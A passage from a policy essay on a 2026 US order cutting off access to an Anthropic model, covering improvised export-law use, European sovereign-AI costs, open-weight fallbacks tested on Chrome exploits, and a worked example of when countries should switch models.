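Froman also blames "ad hoc legal contortions". Improvisation by officials would explain why the order was so broad that it hit allies, American companies and the government's own agencies, why it contradicted a policy that was ten days old, and why it lasted 18 days. Neither dominance nor mutual dependence explains these things. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules the department may have no option but private, one-off orders. The White House called the ban "a last resort", according to CEPA, a Washington research institute.

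When officials improvise the law, they can also act on personal or political motives. If weaker models could do what Fable did, the bypass alone does not explain why officials acted against Fable. Just Security mentions speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Froman offers another theory, that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials' concern about hacking was real and went beyond one company, but they do not rule out a grudge against Anthropic as well.

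Farrell and Newman expected a state without suitable institutions to be unable to cut users off. The American government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 qualifies their theory. The government had jurisdiction over the company but no law written for access to models, so it stretched one written for exports. That was enough because Anthropic obeyed before any court could rule. A state may therefore be able to use a chokepoint briefly with unsuitable laws, though it would probably need better ones to keep a company's foreign customers cut off for years.

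### Countries without frontier developers

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, meaning everyone else. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think losing access to a frontier model would not yet be a disaster, because basic security failings still cause most successful cyberattacks, but they expect the loss to matter more as models improve.

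European officials renewed their push for sovereign AI after the order. Catching up would be very expensive, because the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years. The EU's main plan for large AI data centres, announced in February 2025, aims to raise €20 billion, most of which would be spent over several years and across several sites. The data centres will need advanced chips, most of which American companies design. Sovereign AI would make Europe safer from another order like the one in June, but Europe would still depend on American chip policy.

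Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries against trying to train frontier models. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic machines, sharing capacity with neighbours, and keeping open-weight models as a backup. Open-weight models are useful for this but clearly weaker than the best closed models. In July, British and American government testers tried the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and the best closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get worse results from them.

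An invented example shows when a country should switch from a better American model to an open model on its own machines. Suppose the American model is worth 100 a year to the country and the open model is worth 80. If Washington cuts off access, the country loses 150 that year because its ministries and hospitals must change systems in a hurry. With a chance *q* of being cut off, the American model is worth 100 − 150*q* on average. The country should switch if this is less than 80, meaning *q* is above about 13%.

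| Value of the open model | Loss if cut off | Switch if the chance of a cut-off is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 150 | 13% |
| 90 | 150 | 7% |
| 80 | 50, with the open model already installed as a backup | 40% |

The June order raised many governments' estimates of *q*, and better open models lower the risk that a country should accept. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* similarly argues that American leverage will last only while the gap in capability is large and the terms are credible. As the last row shows, a country with a backup has less reason to stop buying American models, but cutting it off would do only a third as much damage. Washington may therefore keep the customer but lose most of its leverage.

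Substitutes can also fail. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company that would let European firms trade with Iran without American-controlled payment channels. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Few banks and exporters used it because they had much more to lose in the American market than to gain in Iran. Open-weight models are easier to adopt because one hospital or ministry can run them without waiting for anyone else to switch.

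Most of the best open-weight models come from China. A country can keep the models it has already downloaded, but it will get new ones only if Beijing lets Chinese companies keep publishing them.
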